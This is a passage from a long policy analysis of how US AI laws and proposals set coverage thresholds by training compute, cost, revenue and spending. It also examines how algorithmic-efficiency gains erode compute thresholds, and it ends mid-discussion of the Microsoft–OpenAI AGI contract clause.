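At $1 an hour: 69.4 million × $1 ≈ $69 million

The bill would have covered the model at $2 an hour but not at $1. The cutoff is $1.44. Below that price, the compute figure no longer matters, and the effective threshold is the amount of computing that $100 million buys, which is 1.44 × 10^26 operations at $1 an hour and 2.9 × 10^26 at 50 cents. Faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones. A chip that is four times as fast and rents for $4 an hour also brings the cost down to $69 million.

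This result is appropriate if the test is meant to exempt companies with small budgets. But the test would have exempted models because they were cheap, and a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous whether it cost $69 million or $139 million. Indexing the $100 million threshold to consumer prices would have made the problem worse, because most prices rise while the price of computing falls.

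The term "average market price" would also have caused arguments, because cloud companies charge more for chips rented by the hour than for chips rented under a long contract. If the rate is $2.50 an hour without a contract and $1.30 with one, the same training run costs either $174 million or $90 million. The bill left the first assessment to the developer.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting more broadly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of the next bill, *SB 53* (2025), quotes his demand that regulation "keep pace with the technology itself".

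### Why California turned to revenue

SB 53 began without a financial condition, and in early July 2025 it covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, saying it wanted to avoid overburdening smaller startups. In September, the committee listed an increase to $500 million among the changes legislators had since made to answer the bill's opponents.

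The final law requires every developer of a model above 10^26 operations to report serious safety incidents and publish a short report on each new model, including its release date, languages and intended uses. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe their risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

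A revenue threshold is easier to apply than a training-cost threshold because companies already calculate their revenue, and it doesn't depend on chip prices. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer knows in January which duties it will have for the rest of the year.

The revenue threshold is a poor guide to who can afford to comply, though. The law counts all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to AI. A new AI lab owned by a supermarket chain would be a large developer as soon as it started training a big enough model, while a lab funded by investors would never become one if it sold nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence reached a valuation of $32 billion without a product on sale.

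Legislators also changed who could revise the figures. Under the July text, the state's attorney general would have redefined "large developer" by regulation from 2027. But if the attorney general found that less wealthy developers, or ones well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk, they could only report this to the legislature. By September, legislators had removed the attorney general's power entirely and instead required yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, with the first due by January 1, 2027.

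New York made a similar change. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to models above 10^26 operations whose computing cost more than $100 million, and to models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended act uses California's revenue test of $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws, and finds that a federal draft of June 2026 largely shared the three states' definitions.

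### Before or after the partner's share

SB 53 uses the term "annual gross revenues" without defining it, so how to count sales through partners is open to dispute. Many customers buy access to an AI model from a cloud company, which keeps part of the price. Under US accounting rules, if the developer controls the service before the customer receives it, the developer records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost. If the cloud company controls the service instead, the developer records only what the cloud company passes on.

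Take a developer with $300 million in direct sales and another $300 million through partners that keep 35 percent:

Gross: $300 million + $300 million = $600 million

Net: $300 million + (0.65 × $300 million) = $495 million

The developer's customers and profit are the same either way, but it counts as a large developer only under the gross figure. The word "gross" in the statute supports using the higher figure, but the developer could argue that money it never controlled was never its revenue.

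The right method depends on contract terms such as who sets the price and who is responsible if the service fails. A company just above the threshold could therefore drop below it by renegotiating its cloud contracts, without losing any sales. OpenAI and Anthropic earn many times $500 million by either method, so the choice matters mainly for smaller developers that rely on cloud companies for most of their sales. Legislators could settle this by defining revenue as whatever customers pay for the developer's models, before any partner takes its share.

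### Revenue and spending in the FRONTIER Act

The leading federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is meant to address labs that have plenty of money but little revenue. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and creates three categories of developer above that threshold. The bill's financial figures are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

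| Category | Financial conditions | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Reports on new models and on serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

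The Canary Institute's post estimates that about five companies are in the top category.

Developers would have to recalculate the totals on the first day of every month. Delaying an invoice until January can spare a company a whole year of SB 53's heavier duties, but here it would gain only a month. A three-year total also keeps a company in its category for some time after it cuts spending. The drawback is that a new lab enters the category late, since one that spends $4 billion a year needs two and a half years to reach $10 billion.

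The bill's text doesn't quite support the Canary Institute post's claim that the spending test catches labs with modest revenue and enormous budgets. A developer must meet both the revenue and spending conditions, so adding the spending test can only narrow a category. The bill reaches more labs than a $500 million revenue test would because its middle category requires only $50 million in revenue over three years and its lowest category has no financial condition. A lab with no revenue and $12 billion in spending would still have only the lightest duties. Joining the conditions with "or" would close that gap, but it would also cover companies with large revenue and small AI budgets.

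The bill defines spending carefully but leaves "gross revenues" undefined. It counts amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, securing or evaluating AI as spending, however the company treats them in its accounts. If a developer buys $900 million of chips for training and spreads the cost over five years, its yearly expense is $180 million, but the bill counts the full $900 million. With this definition, the drafters anticipated the kind of accounting dispute that arises over loan covenants.

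Some spending will still be hard to classify. The same chips may train a model in March and serve customers in April. An investor may supply computing in exchange for shares, and it isn't obvious what the developer has "paid" in that case. Spending on security and evaluation counts, so a company that spends more on safety moves closer to the next category. Casper and colleagues raised the same concern about counting safety training toward a compute threshold.

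The text also has some drafting errors. It prints the compute threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the intended figure. A more serious error is in the definition of affiliates, which covers companies linked by control "through an intermediary" and so, read literally, excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. SB 53 covers both direct and indirect control. A court would probably read the bill to cover both too, but the gap matters because the definition is meant to stop companies from splitting themselves up.

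### A threshold that can only rise

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act lets an under secretary of commerce raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation. The under secretary must review the figures at least every two years, decide "whether an increase is warranted", and publish the reasons. A new figure takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The criteria for choosing a figure could justify raising or lowering the compute threshold, but the official has no power to lower it. The official must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't, taking into account inflation, the cost of training, and progress in hardware and algorithms. The official could therefore exclude models trained with just over 10^26 operations if experience showed they were harmless, but could not cover models trained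 with 5 × 10^25 operations if a better training method made them dangerous.

An upward-only power makes sense for the dollar figures, since inflation nearly always erodes them, but the right direction for compute is debatable. Legislators may also have wanted to prevent any agency from extending its own authority to more companies, a concern that California's legislators seem to have shared when they limited the attorney general. An upward-only power also gives small developers some certainty, because only Congress could extend the law to a company below the federal threshold.

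This design may make a mistaken increase permanent. For example, the under secretary might raise the threshold to 10^27 operations in 2029, and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 might then cause a disaster in 2030. Withdrawing the increase would lower the threshold, and it is unclear whether a power to "increase" it allows that. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide the question without deferring to the agency. A cautious official might therefore never raise the threshold.

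States might not be able to fill the gap either. According to Trahan's office, the bill would stop them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

The Canary Institute wants to reverse the agency's power, so that it could lower the compute threshold but not raise it. The agency could then cover newly dangerous small models, but it could not exclude companies that pose no risk when cheaper training brings them over the threshold. Letting the agency move the threshold in either direction, with the same 180 days' notice, would fit the bill's own criteria better.

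### Anthropic's two versions of 10^25

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed returning to the European compute threshold. Its June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework* recommends that federal duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026).

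This combination handles the lab without revenue better than SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act does, because high spending alone is enough to meet the threshold. It also counts only revenue from AI, so a supermarket chain's grocery sales would no longer matter. However, this makes some revenue hard to allocate. A search company that adds AI answers to its results page would have to decide how much of its advertising revenue comes from AI, and any answer would be partly arbitrary.

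Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. It also expects that dangerous models may eventually need less computing power, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense than one based on training compute.

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The 37-page draft doesn't name the company (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called it "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", referring to the June framework (quoted at length in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

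The translation isn't exact on scope. According to Rijo, the draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained such a model or started to. This lower tier has no financial condition. The draft also has a $500 million revenue test, which presumably defines an upper tier, as in SB 53. In June, a company that met neither financial test had no duties.

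The draft also drew criticism from people who want stricter rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for outside evaluators or decide what makes a model safe. Because the draft would override state laws, any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. Cimino said Anthropic would revise parts of the text.

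### Would 10^25 catch startups?

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticized the draft from the other side. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Later, on November 30, he argued that the leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times more, and that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

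He is right that startups can afford a run of 10^25 operations, which costs about $14 million. The financial conditions determine whether such a run would bring them under the law. The table applies three tests to four invented developers, whose yearly figures stay the same for three years.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: model of 2 × 10^25 operations, $20 million in revenue, $60 million in AI spending | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
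| Research lab: model of 3 × 10^26, no revenue, $4 billion in AI spending | Lighter duties | Lowest category | Covered |
| Chatbot company: model of 3 × 10^26, $2 billion in AI revenue, $2 billion in AI spending | Full duties | Middle category | Covered |
| Carmaker: model of 2 × 10^25, $50 billion in revenue (almost none from AI), $1.5 billion in AI spending | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

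The objection fails against the June proposal because the startup would have to multiply its revenue by 25 or its AI spending by almost 17 before the law applied to it. A startup would not have a budget of $1 billion, which would pay for about 72 training runs of 10^25 operations a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* likewise describes the June test as covering only a small number of developers.

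The October draft is more exposed, because its lower tier would include the startup. How much that matters depends on the duties in that tier. A short report on each new model, like the one SB 53 requires of smaller developers, would be a minor expense for a company that has just spent $14 million on a training run, but regular outside evaluations would be a substantial burden.

Most AI startups build on somebody else's model, so "most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration if it means companies that train large models from scratch. It is more plausible if the law also counts companies that only adapt an existing model. If a startup fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B for a few thousand dollars, the modified model's total training compute, including the original training, is far above 10^25 operations.

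SB 53 avoids this result because it covers a developer only if the developer itself has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. SB 1047 had a separate fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, and the EU has its one-third rule. In Rijo's description of the October draft, a frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model. Unless the full wording limits this to the developer's own computing, a court would have to decide whether fine-tuning a model counts as training it. That decision could affect far more companies than raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would.

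Sacks and Anthropic also disagree about what the threshold should track. Sacks compares 10^25 with the best models, and by that standard it is clearly too low. Anthropic based the number on its understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model needs. If the best models are far past that point, a model trained with a hundredth of their compute can still be dangerous. 10^25 can therefore be below the frontier without being too low for Anthropic's purpose, but Anthropic's framework gives no evidence that the number is right.

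### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that a company's very large spending on AI research and development, rather than any property of its models, should trigger regulation. One of their reasons is that many risks come from how a company behaves rather than from any one model. For example, a developer may guard its models badly against theft, or use an unreleased model internally without enough supervision. New training methods can also make a compute threshold out of date, while a company that spends billions on AI research is likely to stay near the frontier whatever methods it uses.

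Earlier drafts of SB 53 illustrate the effect of a company-based rule. Under the July 2025 text, a developer that created one model above 10^26 operations counted as a large developer, and its duties extended to its other foundation models. It could leave some of those models out of its safety plan but had to explain why they posed no material catastrophic risk. The September version limited the law to models that pass the threshold themselves.

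That change matters most for distillation. Under the July text, a company that had trained a teacher model above 10^26 operations would have had to publish a report on even a small student model before releasing it. The enacted law doesn't treat the student as a frontier model, so the company doesn't have to publish a report on it. A company-based trigger avoids having to divide computing between teacher and student.

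Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would exempt a small firm that trains a virus-designing model for a few million dollars, however dangerous the model. It is meant for risks at the leading developers, so other laws would have to deal with specialized models like this one.

A spending threshold also requires a definition of AI spending, and the FRONTIER Act's is broad. It isn't limited to general-purpose models, so it would include a carmaker's work on automatic braking and a retailer's on product recommendations. The broad definition is workable because the bill applies the spending test only to developers that have already passed 10^26 operations. A law without that filter would need a narrower definition, and companies would have a reason to label their research as something else.

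Ball has also drafted a statute with a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over 12 months. The draft settles some questions that the EU's Digital Services Act left open. It defines a user as a distinct person in the United States who, in a given month, starts at least one "authenticated" session or makes a request through the developer's programming interface. It counts similar products together, and does the same for affiliates.

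A count of logins is easier to check than Zalando's estimate of who had seen which product page, but a developer could lower the count by letting people use its chatbot without an account. People who reach the model through another company's app may not be counted either, since the requests come from that company.

Anthropic's June proposal is already close to company-based regulation, because its compute condition will exclude very few of the companies that pass its spending test. At $2 per chip-hour, a company with an AI research budget of $1 billion a year can pass 10^25 operations by spending 1.4 percent of that budget on a single training run. Passing 10^26 would take 14 percent. The higher threshold would still exempt the carmaker in the table, though any of its better-funded suppliers could also train a model of that size.

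## How well training compute tracks what a model can do

Lawmakers who set thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 operations assumed that a model trained with more compute can do more. They had good evidence for this, because researchers had found that language models improve with training compute in a regular way, described by formulas called scaling laws. But scaling laws compare models built with the same methods, and developers improve their methods every year.

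### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper also gave the formula for counting operations, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. A common version of the curve is:

L = E + A ÷ C^α

L is the loss and C is training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find A and α by experiment. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an α of 0.093 for small models of a modern design. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 19 percent of the avoidable loss, the part above E. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), using different data, found an α of 0.154, at which the same increase would remove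 about 30 percent. A developer can fit such a curve to a few small models and forecast the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

Regulators care about abilities, though, and loss is only a rough guide to them. Heim and Koessler note that on some tests larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until developers made them larger still. On other tests an ability seemed to appear suddenly, partly because small gains in accuracy on each step compound over a long task. If a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time succeeds in about 11 percent of attempts, and one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time succeeds in about 60 percent.

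*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures capability directly by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale. Its method estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together, so it can compare models that were never given the same test. The calculation doesn't use training compute, but capability on this scale still rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points.

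In the same data, most of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 must have come from something other than training compute. Within three generations of Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.39 points on average. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1.60, and GPT-5 scored 2.65. At the Llama rate, that gain would have required about 500 times as much compute, but the largest known training runs grew only about ninefold between late 2023 and early 2025.

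### How fast a fixed threshold drifts

Better methods and data reduce the compute that a given level of ability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years it is:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t

Suppose an ability takes C₀ = 10^26 training operations today, and this requirement falls by a factor of g each year. It would drop to 10^25 in about 2.1 years at g = 3, or in one year at g = 10. A threshold meant to keep covering the same ability would have to fall just as fast.

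The figure of 10^26 dates from October 2023, a little over three years ago. At g = 3, an ability that needed 10^26 operations then would need about 3.3 × 10^24 now. At g = 10, it would need about 8 × 10^22, which is below the EU's indicative figure for calling a model general-purpose. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run would cost about $4.6 million at g = 3 and about $110,000 at g = 10.

Cheaper chips lower the cost further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with g = 3, this cuts the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability by a factor of 3.9 each year, so an ability that costs $139 million to train costs about $9 million two years later.

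### Why estimates run from 3 to 60

This calculation depends on g, which is not well known. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year.

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who in 2024 analyzed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data and its date, and calculated the yearly gain from the effect of the date. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main run on large amounts of text. They also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho concedes that this assumption is clearly false. He also notes that, according to one critic, the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of his estimate.

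Ho and colleagues used their capability scale for a new estimate in 2025. They first worked out how many points extra compute adds when the methods stay the same, using the Llama models. They then measured how much leading models had gained each year beyond what compute explained, which was 0.297 points. Compute adds 0.168 points for each unit of its natural logarithm, so the yearly saving is:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

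The 0.168 is the weak point because it is an average over only 12 models. Using only the Llama 2 models would give a g of 4, and using only the Llama 3.1 models would give 20. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family, the range for g is 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimates. Scher took an index that averages ten tests and, for each score level, found the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. He then fitted a line to the records from 2023 to 2025. Across score levels, the compute required fell by a median factor of 16 a year. The weighted average was 57, which he rounds to 60, but extreme cases affect it strongly. At one score level, the requirement apparently fell by a factor of 30,000 a year, which can't be a real rate of progress. A commenter objected that the results were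 driven by Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used a great deal of compute for their ability. Without those two models, the average falls to 44, but the median stays at 16. Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true value lies between 2 and 200.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the tests with a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about 40-fold a year. This estimate is based on only one pair of models, but it doesn't depend on fitting a line to a handful of records.

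Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, rather than comparing published ones, and removed improvements one at a time to measure how much more compute each model then needed to perform as well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their combined effect was smaller than the product of their separate effects. The important exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale, reaching 29-fold in the experiments and, by extrapolation, several hundredfold at the compute levels of 2023. In total, Gundlach and colleagues account for a gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year.

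If the largest gains appear only at large scale, then g in the drift formula is not the same for every model. For a model trained with 10^16 operations, the gain over a decade may have been only about 20-fold, which is less than the gain from better hardware. The rate also depends on the baseline, since the same series of new models improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. However, the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM experiments, and the experiments left out better training data and everything developers do after pre-training.

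Better data may explain the gap between low and high estimates of how fast training efficiency improves. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Ho argues in an Epoch AI article that much of the gain came from carefully filtered text and from text written by other models. His best guess for the yearly gain is a factor of 10, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. With data and model size held fixed, the gain in Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) is only about 1.6 times a year.

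| Estimate | What it measures | g | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments with methods up to 2023 | 2.1 | 3.1 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Test scores of leading models, without distilled ones | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including work after pre-training | 10 | 1 year |
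| Scher, median | Least compute that reached each test score | 16 | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | The same | 60 | 7 months |

Scher asks how soon after an ability first appears someone else can reach it with less compute, which he calls catch-up. This is the most relevant question for a law about dangerous models, because the law has to cover followers as well as the leader. A follower can learn from the leader's published methods and train on its model's answers. A regulator should therefore probably plan for a g well above 3, even though the higher estimates are also the noisiest.

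Distillation also affects g. The EU's total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model, so part of the measured efficiency gain comes from compute that isn't counted.

### Ability without more training

Some methods improve a model's answers with little or no extra training compute. One is to let the model compute for longer when it answers. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often running to thousands of words, before it answers. For a model with 40 billion active parameters, a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 4 × 10^13 operations, and one with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 1.6 × 10^15. The second answer uses 40 times as much compute and adds nothing to the training total.

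Ho and Berg, cited in the Epoch AI article, estimated in 2025 that reasoning improved early reasoning models' results on difficult science and mathematics tests as much as about ten times the training compute would have. The effect also appears on the scale of Ho and colleagues, where OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 2.29 at its highest setting and the much larger GPT-4.5, which doesn't reason in this way, scored 2.09. Teaching a model to reason takes some extra training, but in most models up to 2025 this was a small part of the total.

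The extra computing a model uses when answering may make a dangerous ability harder to use, but this is debatable. Scher thinks it rarely does, because the cost per task is usually small. He cites research in which a language model developed working attacks on software for about $24 each. A critic of his estimate replied that the cost still matters for the hardest tasks models can do. Barnett adds that if a dangerous task needs a lot of computing, only large data centers could supply it, and governments can monitor those.

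Distillation reduces training compute more directly. An early example was DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's BERT language model. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 percent of BERT's ability with about 3 percent of the training compute. At that ratio, a model distilled from one trained with 10^26 operations could come close to matching it with about 3 × 10^24. The saving may be larger or smaller for today's models, but it is hard to estimate because developers seldom reveal which of their models they distilled.

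Distillation helps followers more than leaders, since someone must train the teacher model first. A compute threshold can therefore cover the first developer to reach an ability and miss those who copy it. That may be enough for early warning, but it isn't enough to ensure that every model with the ability has safeguards.

The last method is to give a model tools and scaffolding (software that lets it work through a task in stages). With tools, a model that makes mistakes in long division can write and run a short program to do the calculation. Scaffolding can also return the model's failed attempts with the error messages and prompt it to try again. None of this changes the model's parameters, so it adds nothing to the compute counted toward any legal threshold, and a customer can do it years after the developer has finished testing. These techniques account for part of the five- to twentyfold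 gain from improvements after the main training run.

Heim and Koessler, who reported that gain, think additions to a finished model are unlikely to let it skip several generations, and that some work better on larger models. They suggest that regulators leave a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements. Legislators worried about what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do today would therefore set the legal threshold at 10^25.

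### A number that fails or a filter that works

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk, and warned that fixed thresholds could soon become obsolete. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn make a similar case with newer examples in *Beyond FLOPs* (2026). Google DeepMind's Griffin, for instance, was trained on less than a sixth as much text as comparable transformers but performed about as well. For models of the same size, that means less than a sixth of the compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn expect more designs like this to make the thresholds in current laws obsolete.

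They also worry that a developer might stop training just below the threshold and release a model that makes more mistakes than it would have with further training. This seems unlikely to happen often where the duties are light, because a worse product would cost the company more than sending a notification. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn agree that a law needs a clear dividing line, since a test with many qualitative parts would leave developers too uncertain. They don't propose another number.

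Heim and Koessler accept many of Hooker's points about compute as a proxy but think she misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which they see as only an initial filter. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends compute thresholds on similar grounds. It distinguishes rules that limit what a developer may do with a model from rules about how the developer works, such as a duty to register the model. If a registration rule covers the wrong company, the company does some unnecessary paperwork, which Casper and his coauthors regard as negligible next to the risks.

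The filter argument is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models. It is a weaker answer to Hooker's warning about obsolescence, because as training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. The argument therefore supports a low or regularly adjusted threshold better than it supports keeping 10^26.

Heim and Koessler also expected compute to become a worse proxy slowly, if at all. Reasoning models arrived within months of their paper, and on some tests their gains soon matched those from about ten times more training compute. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the best models improved by 0.35 points a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Still, among models built at a similar time with similar methods, those trained with more compute are generally more capable. Compute can therefore still be useful to regulate,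 although Hooker is right to criticize fixed thresholds.

A more direct correction would be to regulate effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. A model trained with 10^25 operations using methods ten times as efficient as those of a base year would count as 10^26. Heim and Koessler compare a good version of this measure to GDP per capita, but they advise against using it in law for now. Researchers haven't agreed on which test should define efficiency, and outsiders would need details of a company's methods to check its figure. Estimates of the gain vary so widely that, after two years, a regulator correcting a threshold of 10^26 would reduce it to 1.1 × 10^25 at g = 3 but to 2.8 × 10^22 at g = 60, a 400-fold difference.

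### Whether the threshold should rise or fall

Growing efficiency is a reason for regulators to lower a raw compute threshold. However, Heim and Koessler describe the rate of efficiency gains as the upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall, because a given ability may also become less dangerous. If defenders use AI to repair software faster than attackers can use it to find flaws, a hacking ability that was alarming in one year may be tolerable two years later. An ability can also become more dangerous, for example if more people want to misuse the technology.

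A small extension of the drift formula shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that society adapts well enough each year to tolerate models worth a times as much training compute, with methods held constant. The threshold for a fixed level of danger is then:

T(t) = T₀ × (a ÷ g)^t

It falls if a is smaller than g, stays the same if they are equal, and rises if a is larger. Nobody has measured a, but even at the lowest g in Barnett's range, a would have to be at least 3 to justify leaving a threshold unchanged.

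Regulators may instead want to cover whichever models are the most advanced at the time. Heim and Koessler favor covering these models because their dangers are the hardest to predict. As regulators learn that older models are safe enough, they can raise the threshold past them. The threshold should then rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which has grown about fourfold a year. The table shows where a threshold of 10^25 would be after two years under each aim.

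| Aim of the threshold | At g = 3 | At g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same level of ability, no adaptation | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^23 |
| Same level of danger, with a = 2 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Leading edge | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

Even at g = 3, the thresholds for a fixed ability and for the most advanced models end up 144 times apart. People who agree on all the technical facts can therefore recommend opposite changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues advised raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, which fits the AI Act because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones. Barnett wants governments to be able to prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, so he concludes that the threshold must fall as efficiency improves. The federal FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches awkwardly, since it addresses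 an absolute danger but its compute figure can only rise.

A law can pursue both aims with two thresholds. A rising threshold could require the developers of the largest models to look for new dangers, and a falling one could require safeguards against known ones. The falling threshold is much harder to sustain, because efficiency also lets more people reach it. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million and one of 10^23 about $140,000, which many startups and university departments can afford. Heim and Koessler call this a regulatory dilemma.

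Barnett thinks regulation through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card that performs 10^14 useful operations a second completes about 3 × 10^21 in a year. If training such a model took 10^26 operations today, the formula implies that the card could do it in a year after about nine and a half years of progress at g = 3, or four and a half at g = 10. Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest this would take longer, because improved designs help small training runs much less than large ones. Their experiments didn't test distillation or better data, though, and either could shorten the time. Well before a single card was enough, a falling threshold would cover so many developers that regulators could no longer use notifications to decide which ones to examine.

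## The Microsoft–OpenAI clause on artificial general intelligence

A contract can try to set a threshold based on what a model can do instead of on training compute, which may be an unreliable guide to ability. Microsoft and OpenAI tied part of their partnership to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most of the work people do. They kept the clause for nearly seven years before removing it. During that time, they changed the test for AGI once and also changed, once, who would decide whether it had been met.

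| Agreement | Test for AGI | Who decided | What AGI would have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to technology from then on |
| 2023 | Able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI | The same |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods |
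| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

### A definition and a board

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which until that year had been purely a nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. AGI itself would stay with OpenAI. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's charter.

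The definition is less measurable than it sounds, because "most" could refer to the number of jobs or to their value. In a hypothetical economy with 100 workers, 70 earn $30,000 a year and 30 earn $150,000. If a new AI system outperformed only the 30 well-paid workers, it could do just 30 percent of the jobs, but those jobs would account for $4.5 million of the $6.6 million in wages, or 68 percent. The system would therefore count as AGI only if "most" referred to value.

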